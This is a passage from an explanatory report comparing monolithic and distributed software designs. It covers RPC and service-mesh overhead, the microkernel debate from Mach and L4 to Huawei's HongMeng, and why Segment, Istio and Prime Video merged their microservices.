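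Calls also use processor time, which a company pays for even if no customer notices a delay. *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer* (Kanev, Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2015) sampled processor activity on more than 20,000 machines in Google's data centres over three years, while they served real users. Between 22 and 27 per cent of processor cycles went on six kinds of shared low-level work, which the paper calls the "datacenter tax": packing and unpacking data, RPCs, copying data, compression, memory allocation and hashing (computing short codes from data).

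The datacenter tax includes more than the overhead of service boundaries, since a monolith also allocates memory, copies data and compresses files. The method can't cleanly separate that overhead from the rest, because it counted each sample towards whichever function was running at that moment. Memory allocated for an RPC, for example, appears under memory allocation.

Seemakhupt and colleagues came closer to measuring the calls themselves, which they found used 7.1 per cent of all cycles. Compression took 3.1 per cent, networking 1.7, packing and unpacking 1.2, and the RPC library 1.1. Chen and Wu (2023), in *Remote Procedure Call as a Managed System Service*, cite a Google figure of roughly 10 per cent for RPC library code, which suggests that studies define these categories differently. Merging Google's services would not eliminate all of the 7.1 per cent. A single procedure, which writes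 data to disks on other machines, made up 28 per cent of all calls, and a monolith that kept its data on those disks would still have to make them.

At a company of Google's size, a few per cent of processor time is a lot of money. Yet the number of RPCs Google makes per unit of processor time rose by 64 per cent over the 23 months. The researchers attribute this partly to more efficient calls and partly to the growth of microservices, which do less work per call. Meanwhile, Google engineers have built a prototype that automatically decides which parts of a program to run together.

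### The cost of a proxy beside every service

Many companies add another layer, called a service mesh, which handles security and routing for all calls between services. Usually, each copy of a service has its own proxy, or "sidecar", a program that intercepts everything the service sends or receives. A message from the order service to the catalogue then passes through both services' sidecars, which takes three connections instead of one. The survey *Service Mesh* (2024) describes the extra copying and system calls that result, and cites measurements in which a mesh raised latency by up to 185 per cent and needed up to 92 per cent more processor cores.

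Most of this overhead comes from reading the messages. In *Meshlib*, Mostafaei and Van Liempd (2026) tested Cilium, a widely used service mesh that can check calls at two levels. Checking only which service was connecting to which added almost no overhead. Sending each request through a proxy that reads its contents roughly tripled both latency and processor use. Unpacking the messages accounted for 62 to 77 per cent of the added delay.

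The check that takes less computation is often too crude. In Mostafaei and Van Liempd's example, a login service needs to look up users in the user-management service but has no reason to create them. Requests to look up users and requests to create them go to the same address, so a proxy has to read each request to tell them apart. Without that check, an intruder who took over the login service could create a secret account. Mostafaei and Van Liempd moved the check from the proxy back into the receiving service, which has to unpack the request anyway. On a test application with 37 services and 126 access rules, their version had the lowest latency of the meshes they compared.

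Other recent tests also attribute the overhead to sidecars. *Technical Report* (2024) compared several meshes and found that encrypting calls and checking identities at both ends barely changed latency, but used noticeably more processor time and memory. The sidecar version of the Istio mesh had the highest overhead. *MANATEE* (2026), which tested meshes on a platform for mobile-network software, found that Istio's sidecars added 60 to 75 per cent to latency. Istio's newer "ambient" mode, which has no sidecars, added 11 per cent in a test with a sudden burst of traffic and 53 per cent when traffic rose gradually. Because results varied this much on one platform, a single percentage is unlikely to apply to every system.

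The percentages can also make the overhead seem larger than it is. *TraDE* (2024) cites figures for Istio in which the two proxies on a call's path added about 0.18 ms at the 90th percentile and 0.25 ms at the 99th. Either delay would more than double a 0.15 ms call but add less than 2 per cent to a 15 ms call. Better engineering can reduce the overhead. Chen and Wu replaced the sidecar proxies with a shared RPC service on each machine and ran a standard microservice benchmark up to 2.5 times as fast.

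### The same application built both ways

Google's figures don't show how a monolith would have performed in place of its services. To compare the two directly, Blinowski and colleagues wrote the same small web application as a monolith and as microservices, each in both Java and C#. The application had a light task, which returned basic facts about a city, and a heavy one, which looked for a short route through 10,000 random points. In the microservice version, a gateway received each request and passed it to the service for that task.

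The first tests ran everything on one laptop with six processor cores. On the light task, finding a city, the monolith handled 1.37 times as many requests per second in Java and more than twice as many in C#. Passing the message between services could take as much processor time as finding the city. On the heavy task, computing a route, the monolith was only slightly ahead, because the computation took so long that one extra message hardly mattered.

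The researchers then rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud to run several copies of a service. In the first environment, the heavy task benefited most from extra copies, with throughput rising almost in proportion to their number. The monolith and the services performed about equally when given the same processor capacity. Six small copies were the fastest arrangement, but two larger copies or a single large monolith were nearly as fast and cost much less. In the second environment, the light task gained little from going beyond six copies. Its throughput fell in half of the comparisons, which the researchers attributed to the work of distributing requests. Overall, renting a bigger machine was more cost-effective than renting more machines.

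Nuthalapati cites this study as evidence that microservices achieve higher throughput under heavy concurrent load. The tests simulated only ten simultaneous users, so they can't support that claim. Each request crossed only one internal boundary, so the tests also show little about long chains of services. They slightly favoured the microservices in one respect, because the monolith had to keep both tasks loaded while the microservice version ran only the one under test.

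Earlier comparisons, summarised by Blinowski and colleagues, disagree. Ueda and colleagues found that microservices handled 79 per cent fewer requests than a monolith on the same hardware, while Al-Debagy and Martinek found a difference of 6 per cent in one test and none in another. The applications may have done different amounts of work per call, which would help explain the disagreement, but the programming languages and test conditions also varied.

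### What separate scaling can save

In another of those earlier comparisons, Garces and colleagues found that microservices could be cheaper than a monolith. Infrastructure costs were 13 per cent lower when the team ran the services itself and 77 per cent lower on AWS Lambda. The larger saving came partly from paying only for use.

The bookshop, with its twenty copies of the catalogue service and two of the payment service, shows where such savings can come from. Suppose the catalogue code takes 1 gigabyte of memory and the payment code, which loads a large fraud-detection table, takes 4. Twenty copies of a monolith containing both would need 100 gigabytes. As separate services, the catalogue would need 20 gigabytes and payments 8, for a total of 28, so the shop could rent machines with little more than a quarter of the memory.

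The result is different if processor time limits the shop. Idle payment code in the extra copies of the monolith takes up memory but uses almost no processor time. Both versions process the same number of searches and payments, and the split version also has to pack and unpack messages. Separate scaling therefore saves most when a rarely used part needs a lot of memory or an expensive kind of machine. If the payment code needed only a few megabytes, the shop would save almost nothing by moving it out.

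## Microkernels and monolithic kernels

Operating-system designers argued about service boundaries long before microservices existed. Their boundaries lie inside one computer, so messages don't get lost, and the kernel detects when a process has died. The main remaining drawback is the time and processing each message takes, which engineers cut sharply during the 1990s. Kernels are therefore a useful test of whether designers keep a boundary once its overhead is low.

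### One file read in each design

A kernel runs with the processor's full privileges, so unlike an ordinary program, it can access all memory and every device. During a system call, the processor switches into privileged mode, runs the kernel's code and switches back.

In a monolithic kernel such as Linux, the file system, the disk driver and the networking code all run in privileged mode and share memory. When a program reads a file, its system call enters the kernel, and the file-system code looks for the data in a cache. If the data is there, the kernel copies it to the program and returns. If not, the file-system code calls the disk driver with an ordinary function call, and the program waits for the disk. The read itself needs no switch between processes.

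A microkernel keeps little more than memory protection, scheduling and message passing in privileged mode. The file system and the disk driver run as separate processes. To read a file, a program sends a message to the file system, and the kernel switches to that process. If the data is in the cache, the file system replies and the kernel switches back, for a total of two switches. If not, the read takes four switches, because the file system must also send a message to the driver and wait for its reply. These counts leave out switches to other programs while the disk is working, and the extra message that tells the driver the disk has finished.

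A switch also slows the new process at first. Processors keep recently used data and memory-address translations in small, fast stores. After a switch, these stores hold little of the new process's data, and some processors discard the translations altogether. In return, running the disk driver and the file system as separate processes prevents a bug in the driver from overwriting the file system's memory. A faulty driver in privileged mode can stop the whole computer, as happened to millions of Windows machines in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

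### The argument of 1992

In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, posted a message titled "LINUX is obsolete" to an online group about MINIX, the small operating system he had written for teaching. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki who had started Linux the previous April, replied the same day. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the exchange.

Tanenbaum wrote that the people who design operating systems had all but settled the question: "Microkernels have won." He thought speed had been the only real argument for monolithic kernels, and that measurements of a microkernel called Mach had refuted it. He called Linux "a giant step back into the 1970s" and objected that Torvalds had tied it to Intel's 80x86 processors. He expected other designs to gradually replace those processors and run old programs by imitating an Intel chip in software. In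 five years, he predicted, everyone would be running free GNU software on a fast workstation. GNU was a project to write a free system like Unix, and its planned kernel was a microkernel.

Torvalds agreed that microkernels were "nicer" and that Linux lost on theory and aesthetics. He said he wouldn't have started Linux if the GNU kernel had been ready, and that Linux won "heavily on points of being available now". On portability, he argued that programs needed a standard interface to the kernel more than a portable kernel. He said the kernel was a tiny part of a complete system, and that he had written his in less than a year.

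Their most concrete technical disagreement was about MINIX's file system, a single process that handled one request at a time. Tanenbaum called handling several at once "only a performance hack" that a small PC rarely needed. Torvalds replied that a monolithic kernel handles several requests automatically, because each program that makes a system call does its own work inside the kernel. One user complained that he couldn't do anything else while MINIX read from a slow floppy disk.

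Tanenbaum's main forecast failed for general-purpose computers. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) presents a new microkernel but still describes Linux as dominant on servers and in the cloud. GNU's kernel, the Hurd, did not arrive in time to matter. Tanenbaum called it "high on promise and low on execution" in *Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate*, his 2006 sequel to the original exchange. His forecast about processors was early rather than simply wrong. Intel's design dominated PCs for decades, but phones use ARM processors, as do Apple's current computers, which translate old Intel programs in order to run them. Programmers had moved Linux to several other processors by 1997, so it turned out not to be tied to Intel. Torvalds forecast much less, and his claim that availability would matter more than design held up well.

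The outcome is weak evidence about kernel structure, however, because Linux and MINIX differed in many other ways. MINIX cost $169, and Tanenbaum turned down most requests for new features so that students could still understand the code. One user said he switched to Linux mainly because it was free and Torvalds accepted improvements quickly.

### Why Mach was slow and L4 was not

Mach, from Carnegie Mellon University, was the benchmark for other microkernels in the early 1990s. Its supporters claimed that Unix on Mach ran only about 10 per cent slower than ordinary Unix. Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues (1997), in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems*, looked for evidence of this and found none. Another study had reported a slowdown of about 50 per cent on newer hardware. Many researchers concluded that microkernels were inherently slow.

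Liedtke (1995), in *On µ-Kernel Construction*, argued that earlier researchers had measured particular kernels without asking where the time went. He timed the simplest possible request to Mach, one that does almost no useful work, at 18 microseconds on a 50 MHz Intel 486, or 900 processor cycles. The hardware needs 71 cycles to enter privileged mode and 36 to leave it, so about 800 of the 900 came from the way Mach was built. Liedtke's own earlier kernel, L3, handled a comparable request in 123 to 180 cycles on the same kind of processor. It also delivered short messages 22 times as fast as Mach.

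L3's successor, L4, kept a function in the kernel only if moving it out would make the system impossible to build. Speed was not a sufficient reason. The kernel kept address spaces (the separate memory that each process sees), threads and messages. Processes outside the kernel even decided which memory to give a program. According to a mailing-list summary by Leitl (1996), in *COMP*, the kernel took up 12 kilobytes, and a short message took 250 cycles, compared with 5,750 in Mach. At 50 MHz, the two messages needed to read cached data would take 0.23 ms in Mach and 0.01 ms in L4.

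Härtig and colleagues distinguish first-generation microkernels such as Mach, most of which grew out of monolithic kernels, from second-generation ones that engineers designed from scratch to be small. L4's designers also wrote a different kernel for each type of processor. On the Pentium, for example, they arranged small processes in memory so that the processor could keep its address translations when switching between processes, which made messages at least twice as fast. Liedtke concluded that microkernels are inherently not portable, though they make the rest of the system easier to port. Tanenbaum had recommended that systems both use a microkernel and be portable.

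Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) call the improvement remarkable, given earlier arguments that slow messages might be an unavoidable result of the microkernel structure. But message passing is only one part of an operating system, and Liedtke's figures did not show how a complete system would perform.

### Linux on top of L4

To find out, Härtig and colleagues ran Linux on L4. They turned the Linux kernel into a single process without full privileges, called the Linux server. When a program made a system call, a small library sent it to the server as a message. They changed only the processor-specific part of Linux, since about 98 per cent of its code did not depend on the processor. Ordinary Linux programs and device drivers ran unmodified.

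They compared this system, L4Linux, with ordinary Linux and with MkLinux, a version of Linux that ran on a kernel derived from Mach. On the AIM benchmarks, which imitate many users working at once, L4Linux's maximum throughput was 5 per cent below that of ordinary Linux, and MkLinux's was roughly 35 per cent below. A second version of MkLinux ran the Linux server inside the kernel, which removed much of the boundary between them, but its throughput was still roughly 25 per cent below that of ordinary Linux. Merging the server into a slow microkernel therefore recovered less speed than keeping the boundary and using a faster microkernel.

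The experiment tested a single boundary, between programs and Linux. The file system, the drivers and the networking code still shared one process, so a bug in any of them could bring down all of Linux, though not L4. Molnar (1997), who worked on the Linux kernel, called the paper "largely misleading" in a mailing-list post, arguing that L4 in that form was just a library that passed system calls along. His objection doesn't invalidate the speed result, but the result can't be extended to a system with a boundary around every service. A file read in L4Linux needs two switches between processes even if the data is on disk, because the file system and the driver run in the same process.

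L4 kept the real tables that record which memory belongs to which process, and the Linux server kept its own copy, which doubled the memory the tables used. The benchmarks suggested that this did not slow L4Linux down, so Härtig and colleagues kept the duplicate tables.

### Where the boundaries went

The first versions of Windows NT ran the code that draws windows and graphics in a separate process, and programs sent it messages. In 1996, Microsoft moved most of that code into the kernel in NT 4.0 to make drawing faster. According to Tanenbaum, this was because NT began as a half-hearted microkernel and was too slow on the hardware of the early 1990s. He noted that by 2006 the developers of Windows Vista were moving some drivers out of the kernel again.

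Apple's kernel, XNU, combines Mach with a large body of code from BSD, a version of Unix. All of it runs in privileged mode, which Tanenbaum attributed to the wish for a little extra performance. Chen and colleagues call NT and XNU hybrid kernels. The designers of both kernels kept logical boundaries between services in the code but gave up most of the physical ones, so a fault in one service can still corrupt the rest.

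Linux stayed monolithic. By 2006 Torvalds was arguing less about message speed than about how hard microkernels are to program. According to Tanenbaum, he said that microkernels require distributed algorithms, which are hard to get right, and that sharing data structures between parts of a kernel is useful. Tanenbaum answered that the problems that make distributed algorithms hard, such as lost messages, don't arise within one computer. He also thought shared data led to errors, because programmers have to stop two processes from changing it at the same time. He preferred modules that hide their data, with the hardware enforcing the separation.

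Microkernels did well in products whose buyers paid for reliability. QNX, a commercial microkernel, had perhaps 200,000 installations by 1992. Cisco later used it in its most powerful router, and it is now common in cars. Aerospace and military customers bought a microkernel called Integrity. Qualcomm put a version of L4 in its modem chips, and seL4, a later member of the L4 family, has a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy, 2024) presents a vehicle operating system built on seL4, with separate servers for processes, time, devices, networking and files. In 2006, according to OSNews, a developer of another microkernel, Coyotos, claimed that no monolithic system had ever achieved high robustness or high security. He was promoting his own design, but many buyers of safety-critical systems also chose microkernels.

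These products also tend to be an easier test of the boundaries, since they often run a few programs, chosen in advance, on hardware the manufacturer controls. A phone is a harder test because it runs whatever its owner installs.

### HongMeng: which boundaries survived on a phone

Huawei spent more than seven years developing HongMeng, a microkernel that runs on tens of millions of routers, vehicles and phones. Chen and colleagues, who all worked at Huawei, describe how the company's engineers first put every service in a separate process and then removed some of the boundaries.

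The reason was how often messages crossed them. With all services separate, a router sent about 600 messages a second on average, a vehicle 7,000 and a phone 41,000. Many of the phone's messages passed between the file system and the memory manager. When an app starts, the system makes the app's files appear as part of its memory and loads each piece when the app first uses it. That first use causes a page fault. The memory manager handles the fault and has to ask the file system for the data. Handling such faults for data missing from the memory manager's cache took 16 per cent of app start-up time.

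On phones, the engineers merged these two services. When the services were separate, handling one of these page faults took 7,092 cycles. Replacing the message between them with a function call reduced this to 5,290. Each service still kept its own record of which file data was in memory, and they had to keep the two records consistent. Sharing a single record reduced the time to 3,785 cycles, close to Linux's 3,432. Merging also reduced the memory the two services used from 190 to 120 megabytes.

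Nearly half of the saving in cycles therefore came from sharing data after the message had been eliminated, so faster messages alone could not have achieved that part. This supports Torvalds's point about shared data structures, at least for two services that constantly need the same information. Härtig and colleagues had found the same kind of data duplication harmless in L4Linux, where far less of it occurred.

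Between full separation and full merging, HongMeng has an intermediate option. Some services run in privileged mode, but each has its own region of memory, and processor features stop it from touching the others' regions. The system doesn't have to switch address spaces, so a message takes about half as long as it does between ordinary processes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives attackers more to aim at, and they do not allow third-party code there. A phone uses all of these arrangements:

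| Part of HongMeng on a phone | What separates it from the rest |
|---|---|
| Scheduler, access control and a few basic drivers | nothing: they form the core kernel |
| Layer that accepts Linux system calls | nothing: it runs alongside the core kernel |
| File system and memory manager | a memory barrier around the pair, nothing between them |
| Process manager | a memory barrier |
| Linux drivers and power manager | a full process boundary |

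The engineers moved one other frequent task into the core kernel. When a program needs a fresh piece of memory, the kernel can hand out one that the memory manager set aside earlier, without sending the manager a message. The manager still decides in advance what the kernel may give out.

Vehicles run the same code with a different configuration, in which every service is a separate process. Every service is also a separate process in the part of a phone that protects secrets such as keys. If a driver there fails, the system can restart it within a few hundred milliseconds.

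Letting the services run either separately or merged took extra work. The engineers built a tool that automatically turned access to the shared file records into messages when the services were separate, but the result was too slow, so they wrote one version for separate services and another for merged ones. Waldo and colleagues had similarly argued that one interface cannot work well for both local objects and remote ones reached over a network.

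Chen and colleagues compared HongMeng with a version of Linux that Huawei had already tuned for earlier products. The 30 most popular apps started 17 per cent faster on HongMeng on average, and typical tasks needed 19 per cent fewer instructions. In vehicles, start-up time fell from 1.5 seconds to 0.6. Some basic operations were slower than on Linux. Creating a process by copying an existing one took about four times as long, and creating a thread took nearly twice as long. The faster app starts came partly from a new scheduling policy, so they don't isolate the effect of the kernel's structure, but they show that a system can keep many of its boundaries and still compete with Linux on a phone.

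### Compatibility and speed

HongMeng had to run existing Linux software before its speed could matter. Phone apps usually arrive already compiled, and Huawei can't recompile them, so the kernel has to accept the same system calls as Linux. Drivers were a bigger obstacle. A router needed fewer than 20, while phones and vehicles needed more than 700, which Chen and colleagues estimated would take over 5,000 person-years to rewrite. HongMeng instead runs Linux drivers, mostly unmodified, in processes that contain the parts of Linux they need. For a few drivers where speed matters most, such as the one for flash storage, engineers rewrote the part that moves data and gave it only a memory barrier. The isolated Linux driver still sets up the device and handles errors. For small blocks of data, this more than doubled storage speed, roughly matching Linux.

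Torvalds was right that a standard interface would let someone replace the kernel beneath existing programs. But Linux's interface also reflects the design of a monolithic kernel. For example, a program can wait until any one of many open files or network connections has something to read. A monolithic kernel looks these up in one central table. In a microkernel, several services may hold the information, so HongMeng's engineers put a central table back in the layer that accepts Linux system calls, which has no barrier between it and the core kernel. Compatibility with Linux therefore directly caused one of the mergers.

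QNX once ran on tablets and phones, but its makers withdrew from that market. Chen and colleagues blame the withdrawal on limited compatibility as well as performance. Tanenbaum attributed the slow spread of microkernels to inertia, comparing it with the failure of Linux and Mac OS X to replace Windows.

Compatibility explains less about Microsoft's and Apple's choices. Both companies controlled their own systems and could ask programmers to adapt, yet both put services in the kernel for speed. Microsoft released NT 4.0 a year before the L4Linux results, so it may have been reacting to messages that were slower than necessary. The 5 per cent figure was public when Apple released Mac OS X in 2001, but Apple had built the system on Mach and would have needed a new kernel to benefit.

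HongMeng is the best evidence of what engineers do when messages are fast and they can choose whether to keep each boundary. Its engineers kept drivers, which contain much code from outside the company, in separate processes. They removed the boundary between two services that exchanged messages constantly and needed the same data, but kept it in vehicles, where messages were less frequent and safety mattered more.

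## Three teams that merged their services: Segment, Istio and Prime Video

HongMeng's engineers merged the file system and the memory manager because the two exchanged so many messages. In 2023 a team at Amazon's Prime Video reported merging its services for a similar reason. Segment in 2018 and the Istio project in 2020 merged theirs mainly because running so many separate programs took too much of people's time.

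### Segment: one service for every destination

Segment's customers send it a record of each thing their users do, such as viewing a page or adding an item to a basket. Segment forwards each record to the analytics and marketing tools the customer has chosen, which Segment calls destinations. In the first version, all records waited in one queue. A worker program took the next record, looked up the customer's settings and sent the record to each chosen destination in turn. If a destination timed out or refused the request because it had received too many, the worker sometimes put the record back in the queue to try again later.

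When a destination went down, its retries filled the queue faster than Segment could add workers, and new records for all the other destinations had to wait. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. It happened often because, according to Twilio's *Centrifuge* (2018), dozens of destinations were failing in some way at any given moment.

The engineers therefore gave each destination its own queue and service, with a router in front that copied each record to the right queues. A failing destination then delayed only its own records. Segment had 10 to 15 engineers when it began adopting services, which its co-founder Calvin French-Owen called "definitely on the early side" in Changelog's *Segment's transition back to a monorepo*.

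At first the code for all the destinations was in one repository, and a broken test for one destination could delay a release of any other, so the engineers gave each destination its own repository too. French-Owen had expected the companies behind the destinations to contribute code for their own tools, which would have made separate repositories more useful. The companies didn't, so one team at Segment maintained everything.

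Much of the code was the same for every destination, so the team put it in shared libraries. One function found a user's name whether the customer had labelled it "name", "Name" or "first_name". Changing a library meant testing and deploying every service that used it. Alexandra Noonan, the engineer who wrote Segment's account of the merger, told Changelog that this would have taken the whole team up to a week. Engineers who were short of time updated the library only for the destination they were working on. Eventually every destination used different versions, and an engineer had to check how a destination's versions behaved before changing its code.

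The services also had very different loads, from a few records a day to thousands a second, so no single set of rules for automatically adding copies suited them all. When a customer suddenly switched on a little-used destination, its service couldn't add capacity fast enough, and an engineer had to do it by hand, sometimes at night. The team was adding about three destinations a month, each with its own queue, repository and service. By the time it had more than 140 services, Twilio reports, three full-time engineers spent most of their time keeping the system running. Segment aimed to deliver records within about 10 seconds, but some took 20 to 30 minutes.

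### How Centrifuge replaced the queues

Merging the services was difficult while each destination had its own queue, because every copy of the merged program would have had to check more than 140 queues for work. Separate queues kept a problem at one destination from delaying deliveries to the others, but one customer's backlog could still delay other customers' records. In Twilio's example, a destination accepts 1,000 requests a second from each customer, and customer A has just put 50,000 records in the destination's queue. Customers B and C have a few records behind A's. Those have to wait 50 seconds while A's go through, even though the destination would accept them immediately.

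A separate queue for each combination of customer and destination would have solved this. Segment needed about 88,000 of them, and its engineers found no queueing product that could handle that many at an acceptable price. They built Centrifuge, which keeps the records in databases instead. A program can only take records from a queue in the order they arrived, so changing the order means copying them. With a database, Centrifuge can pick which records to send next, so B's and C's can go out while A's stay where they are.

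Programs called Directors receive the records. Each Director saves its records in a database that no other Director writes to, so the Directors hardly need to coordinate. It then passes each record to the merged service, which translates it into the destination's format and sends it. If delivery fails, the Director retries at increasing intervals for four hours and then archives the record. At busy times Segment ran between 80 and 300 Directors.

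Segment's "monolith" therefore relied on a large new distributed system. Five engineers wrote 50,000 lines of code over nine months to build Centrifuge and move Segment's traffic to it. During the changeover, records could travel through both the old and new systems, which would have made customers' tools count them twice. The engineers added a lock that let only the first copy through.

A month after the changeover, in March 2018, a popular destination that normally received 16,000 requests a second began to fail. Successful deliveries to it dropped to about 15 per cent of normal. Centrifuge stored about 85 million records over 90 minutes and delivered them all within half an hour of the destination's recovery. Deliveries to other destinations carried on as usual. The retries still needed tuning, because Segment was sending the failing destination about 100,000 requests a second at the peak.

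The new system could thus handle the problem that had led Segment to split its program. But because the code for all the destinations now ran in the same process, a bug that crashed the code for one destination stopped deliveries to all of them. Twilio lists this first among the trade-offs. At the time, the team was looking for a way to prevent such crashes while keeping the destinations together.

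### What Segment gained

To bring all the code into one repository, the engineers chose a single version of each of its 120 outside packages and fixed whatever broke. They also had to fix the tests, which sent real requests to the destinations. Running all the tests could take an hour, and a test could fail because of an expired password. They wrote a tool called Traffic Recorder, which saved each destination's response the first time a test ran and replayed it afterwards. All the tests then finished in milliseconds, and one engineer could release the merged service in minutes.

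Segment made 32 improvements to its shared libraries while it still had separate services and 46 a year later, an increase of 44 per cent. Some retellings wrongly give the increase as 46 per cent. The numbers are small and include improvements of any size. Besides merging the services, Segment moved to a single repository and made its tests faster. Those changes would have helped even if it had kept 140 services, although the team would still have had to deploy them all. Twilio acknowledges that tools could have automated the deployments, but by then the team had other problems with the services.

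One of those problems was capacity. Suppose each of 140 services keeps two idle processes ready for a sudden increase in traffic, for a total of 280. If no more than ten destinations get busy at once, a shared pool needs only about twenty. Separate scaling can save the bookshop memory, but Segment did better with one large pool, which also combined destinations that needed a lot of memory with others that needed a lot of processor time.

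Merging the services also had two smaller drawbacks. A low-traffic destination used to have only a few processes, which kept its customers' settings in memory. After the merger, its work was spread over thousands of processes, so each was less likely to have the right settings in memory. Updating an outside package could also now break several destinations at once.

InfoQ (2020) reports that Noonan later warned against using microservices as a "band-aid" over a system's underlying flaws. Segment's tests are an example. After the engineers put each destination in its own repository, a failing test no longer blocked anyone else's work, so they had less reason to fix it. Because of these failures, changes that should have taken an hour or two took several days.

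### Istio: five expected benefits

Istio is a service mesh whose sidecars carry the messages between services. Separate software, called the control plane, sends the sidecars their certificates, the location of each service and the rules to apply. Until 2020 the control plane was itself a set of microservices. Pilot configured the sidecars, Galley checked the configuration, Citadel issued certificates, and a fourth service added sidecars to newly started programs. A fifth, Mixer, collected measurements and connected Istio to other companies' products.

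Many users found all this hard to manage. TechTarget's *Istio service mesh revamp may ease use, or sow confusion* reports that a rival mesh, Linkerd, had been gaining from Istio's reputation for cumbersome management. In version 1.5, Istio's developers combined the first four services into one program, istiod. Istio's announcement explained the decision by going through five benefits that microservices are supposed to bring.

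The first benefit is freedom to use a different programming language for each service. The developers had written the whole control plane in Go, so they didn't need this freedom. The sidecar had to be fast and was written in C++, but it was already a separate program with a clear interface and stayed separate.

Microservices also let different teams run different services. Several teams wrote Istio's components, and the boundaries between components matched those between teams, much as Conway had observed of organisations in general. But other organisations install Istio, and in most of them a single team or person ran every component. The boundaries had made work easier for the developers but created more work for a far larger number of users.

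A third benefit is being able to release services at different times. Istio's developers had always released every component together, with the same version number, and had never tested a mixture of versions, which made the control plane what Newman calls a distributed monolith.

Separate scaling, the fourth benefit, was worth little because one task, sending configuration to the sidecars, accounted for most of the control plane's running costs. The other tasks used so few resources that scaling them separately would have saved almost nothing.

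The last benefit, security, depends on the services having different powers. Several of Istio's components could change the sidecars' behavior in almost the same ways, so an intruder who took over any of them could do nearly the same damage. The standard installation also left little isolation between them because it put them all in one Kubernetes namespace, a grouping administrators use when assigning permissions.

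A team can check whether its own services have these five benefits by finding out who runs them, when it releases them, what each costs to run and what each has permission to do. The answers partly reflect earlier choices. Istio's developers might have gained two of the benefits by testing mixed versions and narrowing each component's permissions, but they decided that a simpler product would help their users more.

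With istiod, a user starts one program instead of several that have to start in a particular order. To upgrade, the user runs the new version beside the old one and gradually moves traffic across. The components can share stored data, and the size limits on messages between them no longer apply. Istio's developers said istiod used fewer resources and responded faster, but gave no measurements. They kept the existing code and the interface contracts between the components, and called the merger "just a packaging and optimization change".

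Mixer had slowed earlier versions down, so the Istio developers moved its functions into the sidecars as plug-ins instead. At first istiod lacked some functions for users with several Kubernetes clusters, and companies that had written extensions for Mixer had to convert them before the instructions were finished. In TechTarget's report, the analyst Brad Casemore found it ironic to manage microservices with a monolith, and wondered whether this would make customers doubt the developers' judgement. Mendonça, Box and colleagues (2021), some of them Istio developers, noted in *The Monolith Strikes Back* that there were still relatively few industry reports in which the drawbacks of microservices outweighed the benefits.

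### Prime Video: a charge for every step

Prime Video's tool checks live streams for faults such as a frozen picture or out-of-sync sound. The team described the merger in a March 2023 post that is no longer online. All Things Distributed's *Monoliths are not dinosaurs* (2023) notes that the Internet Archive has a copy, and Symmetrical Data Security's *Prime Video Abandons Serverless Distributed Stack for Monolith, saves 90%* (2023) reposts what appears to be the full text.

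The tool has three main parts. A converter turns each stream into frames (individual images) and pieces of sound. Detectors examine these for faults. An orchestrator controls what runs and when. In the first version, each detector was a separate microservice on AWS Lambda, and the orchestrator was AWS Step Functions, a service that carries out a workflow one step at a time. Because the converter and the detectors did not share memory, the converter uploaded the frames to S3, Amazon's file store, and the detectors downloaded them.

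Step Functions charges for every state transition, which is a workflow's move from one step to the next. The tool made several transitions for each second of each stream. At three a second, a two-hour film would take 21,600 transitions, and a thousand simultaneous streams would produce 3,000 every second. AWS also limits transitions per account, and the tool quickly reached the limit. The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus* quotes the engineer Marcin Kolny as saying it hit "a hard scaling limit at around 5% of the expected load".

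The second large expense was passing frames through S3, which charges for requests. Every frame needed an upload and at least one download, and the number of requests grew with the number of streams. DevClass' *Reduce costs by 90% by moving from microservices to monolith* quotes the team's conclusion that the distributed approach "wasn't bringing a lot of benefits in our specific use case".

The team considered fixing the two problems separately but decided to put all three parts in one process. The converter could then pass frames to the detectors in memory, and the orchestrator became ordinary code in the same program. Only the final results went to S3. The program ran in a container on rented machines. According to the team, infrastructure costs fell by more than 90 per cent and the tool could handle thousands of streams, so Prime Video could check all the streams its customers watched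 instead of only the most popular ones.

The team could no longer add capacity for one detector at a time. It kept writing new detectors and soon had too many to fit on one machine. The engineers then ran several copies of the program, each configured to run a different group of detectors, and added a small layer that sent each request to the right copies. Annett's classification includes a similar arrangement, in which a team installs the same package on every machine but has each machine do only part of the work.

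Each copy also converts the video for itself. Conversion takes a lot of computing, and the team had originally made it a separate service so that it would run only once per stream. Repeating the conversion in every copy was still cheaper than storing and moving the frames.

### Cockcroft's reply

The post drew attention because Amazon sells the serverless products that the team had stopped using. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, treated it as evidence against microservices in general, which he called a "zombie architecture". Adrian Cockcroft, who had been a cloud architect at Netflix and then an executive at AWS, replied in *So many bad takes* that most commentators had missed the point. For years he had recommended building the first version of a system quickly from Step Functions and Lambda, then moving parts with long jobs or heavy, predictable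 traffic to containers. He thought the Prime Video team had done exactly that and had reused most of its code. Virtualization Review's *Prime Video Sparks Serverless Debate by Switching to Monolith* quotes him as saying "The result isn't a monolith", because he considered it one long-running microservice.

The team's account supports his version. The engineers wrote that they had never designed the tool to run at large scale, and that serverless components had been a good choice for building it quickly. An engineer who worked on the new version recalls in Usable Bits that when he joined, the team had recently finished a proof of concept and wanted to expand it while cutting its cost.

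Whether the result is a monolith depends on the comparison. The tool is still one small service within Prime Video, but the team combined parts of it that had run separately, so this was a reconsolidation even if it was also ordinary optimisation. CodeOpinion prefers to say that the team simply "refactored", or reorganised its code. Even by Cockcroft's explanation, the boundaries between the parts were a large part of the problem. He describes a design that was acceptable for a prototype but became too expensive as traffic grew, largely because so much had to pass between its parts.

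Sam Newman raised a different objection. In comments quoted by DevClass, he said the case was mostly about how cloud companies charge for functions compared with machines that run all the time, so he expected its lessons to apply more narrowly. The 90 per cent is a reduction in the team's bill, and the amount of computing may have fallen by a different proportion. A company that ran its own orchestration software wouldn't pay AWS for each transition, so the same merger might save it much less. But sending every frame to a file store and back uses network capacity and processor time whatever the price. The team didn't publish how much of the saving came from each change, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how much was due to AWS's pricing and how much to reduced computing.

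### How far the mergers went

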